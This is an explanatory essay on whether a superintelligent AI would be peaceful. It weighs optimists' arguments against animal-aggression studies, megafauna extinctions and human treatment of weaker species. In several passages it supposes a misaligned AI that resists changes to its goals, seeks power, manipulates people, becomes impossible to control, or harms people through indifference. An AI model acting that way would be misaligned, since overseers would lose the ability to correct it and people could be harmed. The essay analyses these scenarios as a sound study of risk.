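# Would a Superintelligent AI Be Peaceful, and Could Humans Coexist with It?

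## The claim that greater intelligence brings peace

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including strategy and social skill. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. Some people fear that it would push humans aside or kill them. Others expect it to be peaceful, and one reason they give is that the more intelligent a creature is, the less use it has for violence.

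Masayoshi Son, who founded the Japanese technology group SoftBank, a major backer of the AI company OpenAI, put a version of the hopeful view to South Korean president Lee Jae Myung in Seoul on 5 December 2025. According to SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025), Son said that AI would become 10,000 times smarter than people, leaving them in the position of a goldfish, since he sees about the same gap between a human brain and a goldfish's. But he said that people try to make their pets happy and "we try to live in peace with them". He added that a superintelligence would have no reason to eat people, since it "does not eat protein". Lee laughed and said he was now a bit concerned.

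He had some cause, since people treat pet goldfish better than most fish, and even pet goldfish live in a bowl that somebody else chose. Hunger is also only one of many reasons to harm a creature. Son has been more guarded on other occasions. Fortune (2017) reported that he predicted in Barcelona that year that a computer would have a thousand times the IQ of an average person within three decades. Asked about the danger, he said it would depend on how people react, though he believed AI would be "our partner". In a message to SoftBank investors, Son writes that superintelligence "cannot just be high intelligence" and must work in harmony with human reason and morality. Meeting that requirement falls to the people who build it, and the requirement would be unnecessary if intelligence brought harmony by itself.

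Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's research arm X, supports the claim with a reason rather than an analogy like Son's. In an August 2025 podcast interview with Steven Bartlett (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he starts from entropy, the tendency of things to fall into disorder. He says that intelligence brings order, and that the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so. He calls this the minimum energy principle. He concludes that a superintelligence would not want to destroy ecosystems or kill a million people, since the killing would waste energy, money and the people themselves. In an interview with Thought Economics, he similarly said that life does not kill off the tigers to save the deer but makes more of both. He hopes that an AI as intelligent as life itself would also create "with abundance, not with scarcity".

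Bartlett asked whether an efficient machine would count the sick as a burden and children as an inefficiency. Gawdat granted that it would stop some habits, such as flying back and forth between London and California, but replied that children are an inefficiency only if one assumes that life is. He is right, but this exposes the weak point of his argument, because what counts as waste depends on the goal. A machine that hates waste will spare people if it already values them or if killing them would waste more than it saves, and hating waste doesn't guarantee either condition. Gawdat came close to conceding this when he told Thought Economics that an AI working on climate change without people's interests at heart would begin by getting rid of humans. He also told Bartlett to expect 12 to 15 years of dystopia, with a clear slide in 2027, and he blames the people who will be using AI, not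 the AI.

Neither man argued in these interviews that the smartest species are the most peaceful. *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence*, by the blogger fchaubard, comes closest to arguing this. The essay cites dolphins, elephants and certain primates as clever animals that show signs of empathy, adds that human empathy has grown along with human intelligence, and concludes that the capacity for empathy and cooperation rises with intelligence "in us, animals, aliens, and AI alike". But empathy does not guarantee peacefulness, since an animal can comfort its companions and still kill its neighbours.

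Alan D. Thompson, an AI adviser who used to work with the families of child prodigies, writes in *Solace* (2025), "The smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be." He relies partly on a century of studies that found gifted children unusually truthful and concerned with fairness. His other evidence is the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to judge which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma. OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored about 56 on it in a study by Microsoft researchers, which Thompson compares with an average of 44 for university students and a score of 50 for one exceptionally gifted child. The older and weaker GPT-3 scored only 30, and Thompson infers that models become more ethical as they grow.

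The scores measure the ability to recognise a principled reason on a written test, and a system that has read a large part of what humans have written about right and wrong ought to be good at that. They don't show how the system would act when it could gain by acting badly. Thompson does discuss one very clever man who acted badly, the bomber Ted Kaczynski, whose IQ was 167, and attributes this to trauma in infancy.

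### What the words mean

Intelligence here means the ability to find effective means to goals across many situations. Researchers who study animals and people use narrower measures, such as brain size or IQ scores, and a result for one measure may not hold for another. The definition of superintelligence given above is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) explained that the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was smart in only one narrow domain. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no single person can but are too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

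A peaceful agent does not use or threaten force to get what it wants, though it may still do harm through neglect or side effects. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. A misaligned AI is not necessarily violent, because it might be able to get everything it wants without force. An AI that faithfully helps an army fight a war is doing what its makers want, but it is not peaceful.

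Coexistence means that humans and superintelligent machines both survive in the same world, however much power or wealth the humans keep. Humans could have little of either and still coexist with the machines, as Son's goldfish do with their owners.

A superintelligence that isn't hostile to people could still harm them if it is indifferent and gives them no weight. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would bear people no malice, but they would be in its way if they tried to alter it, and they live among materials it could use. Gawdat, though optimistic, describes something similar when he imagines humans becoming as irrelevant to the planet's future as apes are now. Much of the reassurance about superintelligence is only about hostility. For example, the argument that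 it would not want to eat people is a good reason not to fear it as a predator, but it doesn't rule out harm from a machine that pursues its goal without considering them.

This was once a question for philosophers and novelists, but it has become practical because companies are now trying to build such machines and are moving fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. Son's message to investors describes AI turning into agents, systems that act on their own and work day and night towards the goals people give them. Estimates of when superintelligence will arrive differ widely. SpaceDaily's report on Son's visit to Seoul said that scientists still consider it a long way off, but that an AI able to outperform humans across most tasks could arrive within a decade. The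 institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, would not rule out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two of writing, and it expects an "unprecedented catastrophe" if developers get there this decade. Its researchers and Son agree about how capable these machines could become but disagree about what the machines would then do.

### Four claims in one

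People who expect a superintelligence to be peaceful tend to mix several arguments. There are at least four, and they need separate names because any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

*The species claim:* Across species, greater intelligence goes with greater peacefulness.

fchaubard starts from the claim that greater intelligence brings peace. If this is true of animals because the most intelligent species raise few young, raise them slowly, and cannot risk losing any, the pattern is no guide to a machine, which has no young. The machine might also have picked up bad values and violent habits in training, and might have uses for the land that people live on. Testing the claim requires comparing how often animals of different species kill their own kind with some measure of their intelligence. Applying the result to AI also requires a reason to think that whatever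 makes intelligent animals gentle would be at work in a computer.

*The better-values claim:* Intelligence leads a mind to better values.

Thompson holds that greater intelligence brings peace, and so does Gawdat, who says that the smartest people, once free of ego, want all species to continue. If any mind clever enough to reflect on killing comes to think it wrong, more intelligent species need not be more peaceful, because most animals never reflect on killing. A machine that did might have violent impulses from its training and a great deal to gain by killing, but it would still refrain because it thought killing was wrong. Studies of whether more intelligent people behave better are relevant to the claim, as are tests of whether more capable AI systems behave better under temptation. An old question in philosophy is also relevant, namely whether anyone can work out by reasoning what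 to want, or only how to get it.

*The missing-drives claim:* Violence comes from evolved drives that a machine would lack.

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never went through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate. But a machine with no fear, anger or ambition could still harm people. If its operators told it to keep its computers cool, it might divert the river that a town drinks from. It would have attacked and threatened nobody, but it would have gained by doing harm and shown no sign of good values. The useful evidence here is how developers make AI systems and how those systems behave, especially whether they resist being switched off or compete for resources despite having no ancestors that needed to.

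*The no-need claim:* A superintelligence would have no need to harm people, or would gain by not harming them.

Son's remark about protein requires no more than this. Even a greedy machine would keep the peace for as long as trading with people brought in more than robbing them. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, considers the worst case, in which an AI has goals incompatible with ours and sees humans as a threat, and questions whether extermination would follow even then. The AI could negotiate, deter people from attacking, or leave for the far greater supplies of matter and energy elsewhere in the solar system. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a related argument from biology. People look after bees for what bees do for them, and an AI might look after people for the same reason, or leave them alone in case they prove useful later.

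Both essays show that extermination is not automatic, but not that it is unlikely. A mind with many available strategies also has violent ones, and its choice depends on what it would have to give up for each. Kornetzke's own list of alternatives includes manipulating people and becoming impossible to control, so some of the outcomes on it are peaceful but unpleasant for humans. The evidence that matters most for this claim comes from bargaining theory, estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity, and the record of how the strong have treated the weak, including how humans have treated gorillas.

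The four claims do not add up to a stronger case for peace, because some of their supporters contradict one another. The Scientific American essay depends on the idea that intelligence supplies means and never goals. If so, Thompson is wrong to expect intelligence to produce kindness. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* also bases its optimism on the absence of natural selection, and warns that meeting aliens much smarter than us would probably go badly because they would have evolved. By fchaubard's reasoning, the same aliens should be kinder than we are. Evidence that intelligence shapes values would support one group of optimists and weaken the other's case.

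A superintelligence could also be peaceful without any of the four. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt. On this view, the peace would come from its designers' success in giving it that goal, and making the machine more intelligent would not bring it about.

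## Whether more intelligent animals kill their own kind less

If the species claim is right, more intelligent animals should show less lethal aggression, which means killing members of their own species, whether adults or infants. Killing prey, as when a wolf kills a deer, doesn't count. Biologists prefer to count killings because they can identify a death more reliably than a threat or a shove.

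### What a thousand mammal species show

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) made the broadest count in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*. They collected records from the scientific literature of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of the total. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species. They then placed the species on the mammal family tree and estimated the percentage for extinct ancestors. They also estimated the percentage expected for humans, based only on our relatives.

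Almost 40% of the species had some record of killing their own kind, and such killings caused an average of 0.3% of deaths across all species. The estimate was much higher for the ancestor of all primates, at 2.3%, and for the ancestor of the apes, at 1.8%. The predicted rate for humans was about 2%, close to what the team found in prehistoric bands and tribes, though some later societies had higher rates and others had lower ones.

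Primates are evidence against the species claim, since they have unusually large brains for their bodies and kill each other more than the average mammal does. Rabbits, hares and bats seldom kill each other. BBC Science Focus' *Meerkats are the most murderous mammal on Earth* notes that the researchers had no record of any killing among the bats they covered. Meerkats had the highest rate, with about 20% of deaths caused by other meerkats. Gómez told The Independent that he was surprised to find such "cute and pacific animals" as meerkats, marmots and ground squirrels so high on the list. But whales fit the claim better, since some have very large brains and they rarely kill each other. Comparing groups of mammals in this way cannot settle the matter, and Gómez and his colleagues did not include any measure of intelligence in their analysis.

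Their figures also combine very different events. They pooled raids on neighbouring groups, fights between males in the mating season, cannibalism and infanticide with accidental injuries and the deaths of young abandoned by their mothers. They did this because researchers have studied some kinds of killing too little to compare them separately. So a species whose mothers desert their weakest young, without using any force, could get the same score as one whose males kill their neighbours.

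Richard Wrangham, a Harvard anthropologist who studies the evolution of war, raised a related objection in National Geographic. He said that chimpanzees and other primates that kill their own kind mostly kill infants, whereas humans often kill adults. He called the "adult-killing club" very small and named wolves, lions and spotted hyenas as members. Three members of the original team later studied only adult victims and reported such killings in more than 350 species in *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, 2021). The two statements are compatible if most of those species kill adults only occasionally. Wolves and hyenas are intelligent, so the short list of frequent killers also doesn't support the claim that more intelligent species kill their own kind less.

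### Quarrelsome species and deadly ones

Supporters of the claim might reply that clever animals are at least better tempered, and therefore kill less. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) tested whether better-tempered animals do kill less, using data on 100 kinds of wild, group-living primates, including humans. It separated five types of aggression: mild aggression within a group, mild aggression between groups, the killing of adults within the group, the killing of adults from other groups, and infanticide. Mild aggression meant threats, chases and bites that don't endanger life. The study used rates for mild aggression, but for killing it recorded only whether anyone had ever seen it in a species, because so few field sites have enough cases to calculate a rate.

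Infanticide occurred in 65% of the primate species. Adults killed adults from other groups in 22% of the species and adults from their own group in 19%. The three kinds of killing tended to occur in the same species, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The frequency of mild aggression was only weakly related to any of them, and the link was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

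This weakens fchaubard's argument, which rests on signs of empathy in dolphins, elephants and primates. Those signs come from everyday behaviour among companions, which is a poor guide to killing. Majolo and colleagues also point out that killing an adult takes mental skill, because the attackers have to cooperate, choose a place for an ambush and judge whether they outnumber the victim. The researchers suspect that most primates, with the possible exception of chimpanzees, cannot plan this far and kill adults only when they happen to find one isolated. If so, more intelligence could make an animal better at killing.

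### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives and have brains of similar size, so intelligence probably doesn't explain a large difference in how often they kill their own kind. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) compiled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, including suspected ones, and a single suspected killing by bonobos. Chimpanzee attackers typically outnumbered their victim by about eight to one, and most victims came from other communities. Researchers have watched chimpanzees more than bonobos, but that can hardly explain a gap of 152 to one.

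Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) followed individual male bonobos and chimpanzees through the day and recorded every aggressive act. Male bonobos attacked other males more often than male chimpanzees did, even when the researchers counted only attacks with physical contact, so bonobos are not simply gentler. Male bonobos were less aggressive towards females, who often outrank them. In both species the more aggressive males mated more. These results fit Majolo and colleagues' finding that primate species with more everyday aggression are no more likely to kill.

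Chimpanzees appear to gain a good deal from killing. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, researchers have followed one very large community since 1995. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. Thirteen lived in one area to the north-east. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees took over that area, which enlarged their territory by 22%.

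The researchers then compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and the chance that an infant would die before age three fell from 41% to 8%. A female who lived to 50 could expect 2.2 of her offspring to reach age three under the earlier conditions and 7.4 under the later ones. Males in the community had fathered all the infants, so the males who did the killing also benefited.

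This compares one community before and after 2009, so something else that changed around then might explain the difference. Chimpanzees live mainly on fruit, and the share of trees in fruit was no higher in the later period, which counts against the most obvious alternative, that fruit became more plentiful. Larger feeding grounds could have left mothers better nourished, and weaker neighbours could have made fewer raids on infants. Some critics argue that chimpanzees kill only because people have disturbed their lives. Wood and colleagues reply that Ngogo is a fairly undisturbed forest with no human settlement on the border of the chimpanzees' territory, and Wilson's team had found no link between killing rates and human impact.

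The same community later split into two groups, and one attacked the other. The primatologist Aaron Sandel saw the first sign in June 2015, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*. Chimpanzees from the western and central parts of the territory usually mingled when they met, but this time a western party heard central chimpanzees nearby, fell silent and ran, and the central chimpanzees chased them. By 2018 the split was permanent. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) documents the violence that followed. The Western group made 24 attacks on the Central group between 2018 and 2024, according to Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026). By April 2026 the known dead were seven adult males and 17 infants, and the fighting had not stopped,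 as Hindustan Times' *Animals in combat mode* (2026) reports.

Some of the victims had been the attackers' friends. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) shows a 2013 photograph of two adult males, Morton and Garrison, sitting together. The split put them in different groups, and in 2024 members of Garrison's group killed Morton. Chimpanzees are intelligent enough to keep track of dozens of companions for decades, but this did not protect Morton. A change in intelligence also cannot explain why the killing began, because many of the animals were the same individuals as before. Splits like this are very rare. Researchers reported one other, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, but Science Media Centre Spain notes that people had been feeding those chimpanzees, which made that split harder to interpret.

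*A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes the death of an infant after two communities met in the Democratic Republic of Congo on 6 August 2024. A male and four females from one community chased a female called Rose out of a fruiting tree and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter, Rouille. The juvenile's adolescent brother took the infant, held her upside down, dropped her about three metres and dragged her along the ground. Chapman, the mother of the juvenile and the adolescent, then carried Rouille until the infant died the next day, and carried the body for two more days.

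Field researchers had not previously documented an infant bonobo's death from an attack of this kind. But no one saw any adult harm the infant, and the body had no wounds that pointed to a lethal attack. Chapman held Rouille to her chest and moved the infant towards her nipples, though she was probably no longer producing enough milk. The researchers consider the death a by-product of the attack on Rose and compare Chapman's behaviour to adoption. They also caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single case. The event shows that bonobos can join forces against an outsider and that an infant can die as a result, but bonobos still kill their own kind far less than chimpanzees do.

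### Is there a link with brain size?

Other animals considered intelligent also kill their own kind. *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, a review of research on mating conflict, mentions an orca who helped her adult son kill an unrelated infant. Pathologists in Scotland have found dead bottlenose dolphin calves with injuries that adult dolphins probably inflicted, and bull elephants sometimes kill one another in fights over females. Intelligence therefore does not rule out killing, but these cases are not enough to tell whether it makes killing less common.

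To find out whether more intelligent animals kill their own kind less, someone would have to compare many species on both intelligence and killing. The two broad comparisons, by Gómez's team in 2016 and by Majolo's team, did not do this. Gómez's team considered whether a species is social and territorial. Majolo's team allowed for group size, diet, territoriality, the ratio of males to females and the size difference between the sexes.

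The closest thing to a test looks at conflict milder than killing. Cowl and Shultz, in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, collected rates of conflict between females in 45 wild populations of 23 primate species, counting threats, submission and displacement as well as attacks. Females in larger-brained species had more conflicts, although the researchers had predicted more restraint. This was true for both total brain size and the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The link with total brain size held after they allowed for group size.

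The result was more favorable to the species claim when Cowl and Shultz divided each female's conflicts by the number of companions she had. Individual pairs clashed less in larger groups, and brain size then made no clear difference either way. Larger-bodied species also had somewhat more conflict, and since large bodies usually come with large brains, it is difficult to tell how much of the effect is due to the brain. In any case, given Majolo's results, we can't infer how often animals kill from how often they squabble. Cowl and Shultz provide evidence against the idea that clever primates quarrel less, but hardly any about whether they kill less.

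Chimpanzees rely on ganging up when they kill, so it matters whether more intelligent primates form coalitions more often. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014), which covers 86 groups of 38 species, found that how often males form coalitions depends on their social and ecological circumstances and has no detectable connection with how clever the species is. This counts against the suspicion that intelligence makes primates more dangerous by letting them cooperate, at least when it comes to forming coalitions.

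### Why a proper test is difficult

A better study would first need a measure of intelligence, and brain size is a poor one. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. Dividing by body weight doesn't solve the problem, because a mouse's brain takes up about as large a share of its body as a person's does. Choosing a different measure can change which species count as intelligent. Powell and Barton note in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* that recent studies contradict one another even on whether large brains are associated with social life or with ecology.

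Testing animals directly is more promising, especially testing self-restraint, the part of intelligence that ought to matter most for peace. In the most common test, an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviewed 143 papers on such tests and found that many of the methods lack reliability and may not measure what they are supposed to. Some small-brained animals do as well as larger-brained ones. Passing the tube test also doesn't show that an animal would spare a rival, and only about 4% of the work looked at restraint in front of another animal, such as a low-ranking monkey leaving food alone while a dominant one is near.

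Another difficulty is that related species are not independent evidence. Lions and tigers both have retractable claws because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one example of retractable claws evolving than to two. The invented figures below show how shared ancestry can affect a correlation. The eight species belong to two families, and higher scores mean greater intelligence.

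| Invented species | Family | Intelligence score | Killings per 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plains | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | Plains | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | Plains | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | Plains | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | Forest | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | Forest | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | Forest | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | Forest | 9 | 3 |

When the eight species are treated as separate cases, the figures strongly support the species claim. The correlation between intelligence and killing is −0.83, and chance would produce one that strong only about once in a hundred tries. Within each family, however, the correlation is exactly zero. On the plains, the two less intelligent species average 6 killings per 100 deaths, and so do the two more intelligent ones. In the forest, both pairs average 2.

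The whole effect comes from the difference between the two families, which may have arisen only once. Perhaps the ancestor of the forest family happened to be intelligent and to live where food was plentiful, and its four descendants inherited both advantages. The data would then amount to one comparison between two ancestors, and a straight line fits any two points. Plentiful food would explain the low rate of killing just as well as intelligence does.

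Statisticians correct for shared ancestry by building the family tree into the calculation, so that close relatives count for less than distant ones. Gómez and colleagues measured how much related mammals resemble each other in lethal violence and got about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means relatedness makes no difference and 1 means species are as alike as expected if the trait had drifted at random down the tree. A plain correlation across mammals would therefore overstate the evidence, possibly by a lot. Cowl and Shultz also corrected for ancestry, but found that relatedness had almost no effect on the link they found between brains and conflict.

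Comparing chimpanzees with bonobos avoids the problem, because the two species split from one ancestor and share most of their inheritance. But this is only one comparison, and a proper test would need dozens of such pairs.

Records of killings are also incomplete. Majolo and colleagues found seven primate species that earlier researchers had listed as never killing adults, although other observers had seen them do so, either before the list was made or since. Few field sites have run for decades, and a team that stays for two years will usually miss a killing that happens once in ten. This probably distorts the comparison, because people like to study intelligent animals and more observation reveals more killings, which could make those species look more violent than they are. Researchers and their assistants follow the Ngogo chimpanzees nearly every day, for example, but no one does that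 for most species of shrew. For whales the error may go the other way, since an attack under water can easily go unseen.

### What group life and ecology explain

Biologists have had more success explaining killing by the way animals live. Gómez and colleagues found more lethal violence in social species than in solitary ones, and more in territorial species than in non-territorial ones. In their 2021 paper, they found that males kill adults more often in species where the sexes differ in size and where males have evolved weapons for fighting each other. Females that kill adults tend to belong to species with infanticide, which the team attributes mainly to mothers defending their young.

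A male who kills another male's infant can father his own sooner, because a mother usually cannot conceive again while she is nursing. According to *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, this kind of infanticide is common in mammals that live in groups with several females to each male, where a dominant male fathers most of the young but doesn't stay dominant for long. Male lions that take over a pride, for example, often kill the cubs. A male bonobo has less to gain from killing infants, because females mate over long periods and give no clear sign of when they are fertile. A male who cannot tell which infants are his might kill his own, as Gareta García and colleagues explain.

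The killing of adults depends more on the risk to the attacker. Most primates can injure an opponent badly, so attacking an equal is dangerous. Majolo and colleagues note that killings are more likely when the attackers greatly outnumber the victim. Chimpanzees travel in parties that change in size from hour to hour, so a large party sometimes meets a neighbour who is alone. Bonobo communities, by contrast, often meet and feed together, especially when food is abundant, and members of different communities groom each other and share food. Conflict between groups doesn't require a large brain, since De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, describe it in animals from social insects to mammals.

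Much of this has no counterpart in a machine, but the part about risk could apply to one. Chimpanzees attack in groups when the victim is alone, and they gain land by doing so. A superintelligence might be in a similar position towards people if it could take what it wanted with little risk to itself, and nothing in the animal record suggests that intelligence alone would stop it.

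## How humans have treated weaker species and societies

How peacefully animals treat their own kind is a poor guide to how they treat other species. Bonobos rarely kill one another, but they hunt monkeys and small antelopes. A superintelligence would not belong to our species, so the way strong species treat weaker ones may be a better guide to how it would behave. Humans are the obvious case to examine because they are the most intelligent species known and have dominated other large animals for tens of thousands of years. One species can't establish a trend, but if intelligence made a species peaceful towards others, we would expect humans to treat other species peacefully.

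### The disappearance of the largest animals

Fifty thousand years ago, the world still had mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial as heavy as a rhinoceros. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Most of the survivors are elephants and rhinoceroses. Small animals, plants and sea life lost few species over the same period.

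The losses were lightest where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors the longest. According to Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022), Africa lost 21% of its genera of large mammals (a genus is a group of closely related species), Eurasia 35%, North America 72%, South America 83% and Australia 88%. The dates also roughly fit the spread of people. Humans reached Australia between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago, and most of its large mammals disappeared between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas, both events came tens of thousands of years later. Even around 8000 BC, when most of these extinctions were over, the world had only about 5 million people.

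The main rival explanation is climate, since the last ice age brought sharp swings in temperature and ended around the time many American species died out. Svenning and colleagues object that earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not kill off large animals in particular. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years, through many changes of climate, before they vanished. In several places, old sediments also show that spores of a fungus that grows on dung became scarce while the climate was fairly stable, which suggests that large plant-eaters became scarce then too.

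Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living large species to test whether climate or people better explained declines in large animals. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent, and researchers can use the differences between the copies to estimate how many animals were breeding at different times in the past. The team fitted a model of temperature and rainfall to each species' numbers between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict later numbers. The predictions were good at first but got steadily worse over the last 50,000 years, when numbers fell much further than predicted. The best of 32 models used only the arrival of people. The team estimates that the number and total weight of large wild animals fell by 92–95% over those 50,000 years.

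This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The best-performing model describes a decline that starts when people reach a region, so it would also fit a decline that something else caused at about that time. Five of the researchers also worked on Svenning's review, so the two papers are not independent.

Other teams blame the climate, at least in part. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) found that large animals in North America declined in step with changes in climate, not with human population growth. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) linked three extinctions there to hunting and five to climate. Direct traces of hunting are also scarce, and some are doubtful. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examines a cut in the leg bone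 of an extinct kangaroo that earlier researchers took for a sign of butchery. People probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviews 360 papers. Of these, 82 attribute the extinctions mainly to humans, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both, while most of the others name no main cause. Opinion depends heavily on the field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers attribute the extinctions to humans and 17% to climate, but in journals on the geology of the period the figures are 15% and 31%. These counts can't establish the cause, but they show that the question is still open for the continents. For islands, nearly all the studies attribute the extinctions to humans.

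Climate and humans together seem a plausible cause of the large mammals' extinction. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, simulated about 2,000 mammal species, including humans. In their model, a harsh climate weakened the large mammals, and the spread of humans then pushed mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths to extinction. If the model is right, people were partly to blame, though they need not have wanted the animals gone. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters who killed slightly more each year than the herds could replace might have wiped out a species over centuries without anyone noticing.

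### How humans use animals today

Humans now make up 36% of the total weight of mammals, and their livestock and pets another 59%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Wild mammals, from mice to whales, make up the remaining 5%. The figure for people is fairly reliable, since it comes from multiplying the world's population by an average weight of 50 kilograms. For wild land mammals, researchers had population estimates for only about 6% of species and modeled the rest statistically. But those 6% account for most of the weight, and better counts would probably change the wild share by no more than a few percentage points.

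The change since 1850 is harder to measure. Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) estimates that the total weight of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, including a fall in marine mammals from 130 million to 40 million. Those figures imply about 70 million tonnes of wild land mammals in 1850, but Our World in Data quotes 50 million from the same research and describes that figure as highly uncertain. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports only that the total has more than halved. Estimates for the time before humans spread are even less reliable, which *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says media and campaigners have largely ignored.

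People also exploit an unusually wide range of species. In *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) examined records for 46,755 vertebrate species kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which maintains the global list of threatened species. They found that people use 14,663 of these species, or 31%, counting any use that takes animals from the wild, including capture for the pet trade. People kill only about 55% of the species they use for food. Use threatens 39% of all the species used.

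The team then compared humans with 19 other predators, including the jaguar and the bigeye tuna, within each predator's range. Humans used between about 5 and 300 times as many species. This compares a whole global economy with the diet of one animal, and records of subsistence hunting cover only 504 species. But the researchers attribute the difference to advanced thinking, cooperation and the technology these made possible, along with trade and culture. In this case, intelligence seems to have led a species to exploit more of the others.

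Animals that people find useful have become numerous but have benefited little in other ways. Cattle alone make up 38% of the weight of all mammals, although their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. Livestock can also crowd out other animals. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that 18 common wild species on Kenya's rangelands declined by 68% on average between 1977 and 2016, while the number of sheep and goats rose by 76%.

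### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, draws a warning from this history that he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people but less intelligent, so their survival now depends on what people do. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their future once machines were more intelligent than they are. Human Progress describes the worry as humans being at the mercy of a superintelligent AI, as gorillas are now at the mercy of humans.

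Hardly anyone hates gorillas, but hunters shoot them for meat, and loggers, miners and farmers clear their forests. Ebola has also killed many of them. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022 and warns that a rise in hunting with guns threatens primates. Many communities that depend on this meat have no tradition of raising livestock or cannot get meat from farm animals. They need food, and the gorillas' interests are not considered.

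Russell's comparison therefore doesn't require a machine that wants to hurt anyone, nor does it show that a machine would hurt anyone. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of gorillas grew from about 250 in 1981 to just over 600 in 2016 because people decided to protect them. Rangers guard them, vets treat the sick ones, and tourists pay to see them, but the gorillas can't make sure that this continues.

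### Where humans have held back

Other animals besides the mountain gorilla have benefited from human protection. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's wolves have increased more than 19-fold and its beavers and bison more than 160-fold, which they attribute to greater tolerance. The bison and beaver increases are so large partly because so few animals were left at the start. Such recoveries are concentrated in rich countries, and about 47% of the world's mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are still at risk of extinction.

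The history of whaling is similar. Governments began to restrict it in the 1960s and banned the commercial hunting of great whales in 1986. Some populations have grown since, but the total mass of marine mammals is still less than a third of what it was in 1850, according to the Weizmann Institute figures. By the time the ban came, whalers had killed most of the great whales, and other oils had replaced whale oil in lamps, soap and margarine, so people gave up little by stopping.

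Laws on animal welfare are harder to explain by self-interest. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822, and the European Union banned bare battery cages for hens from 2012. Britain's 2022 law on animal sentience requires ministers to take account of octopuses and crabs as well as mammals and birds. Hens and crabs cannot reward people for better treatment or punish them for refusing it. So the strong do sometimes restrain themselves because they care about the weak, which supports the optimists' case.

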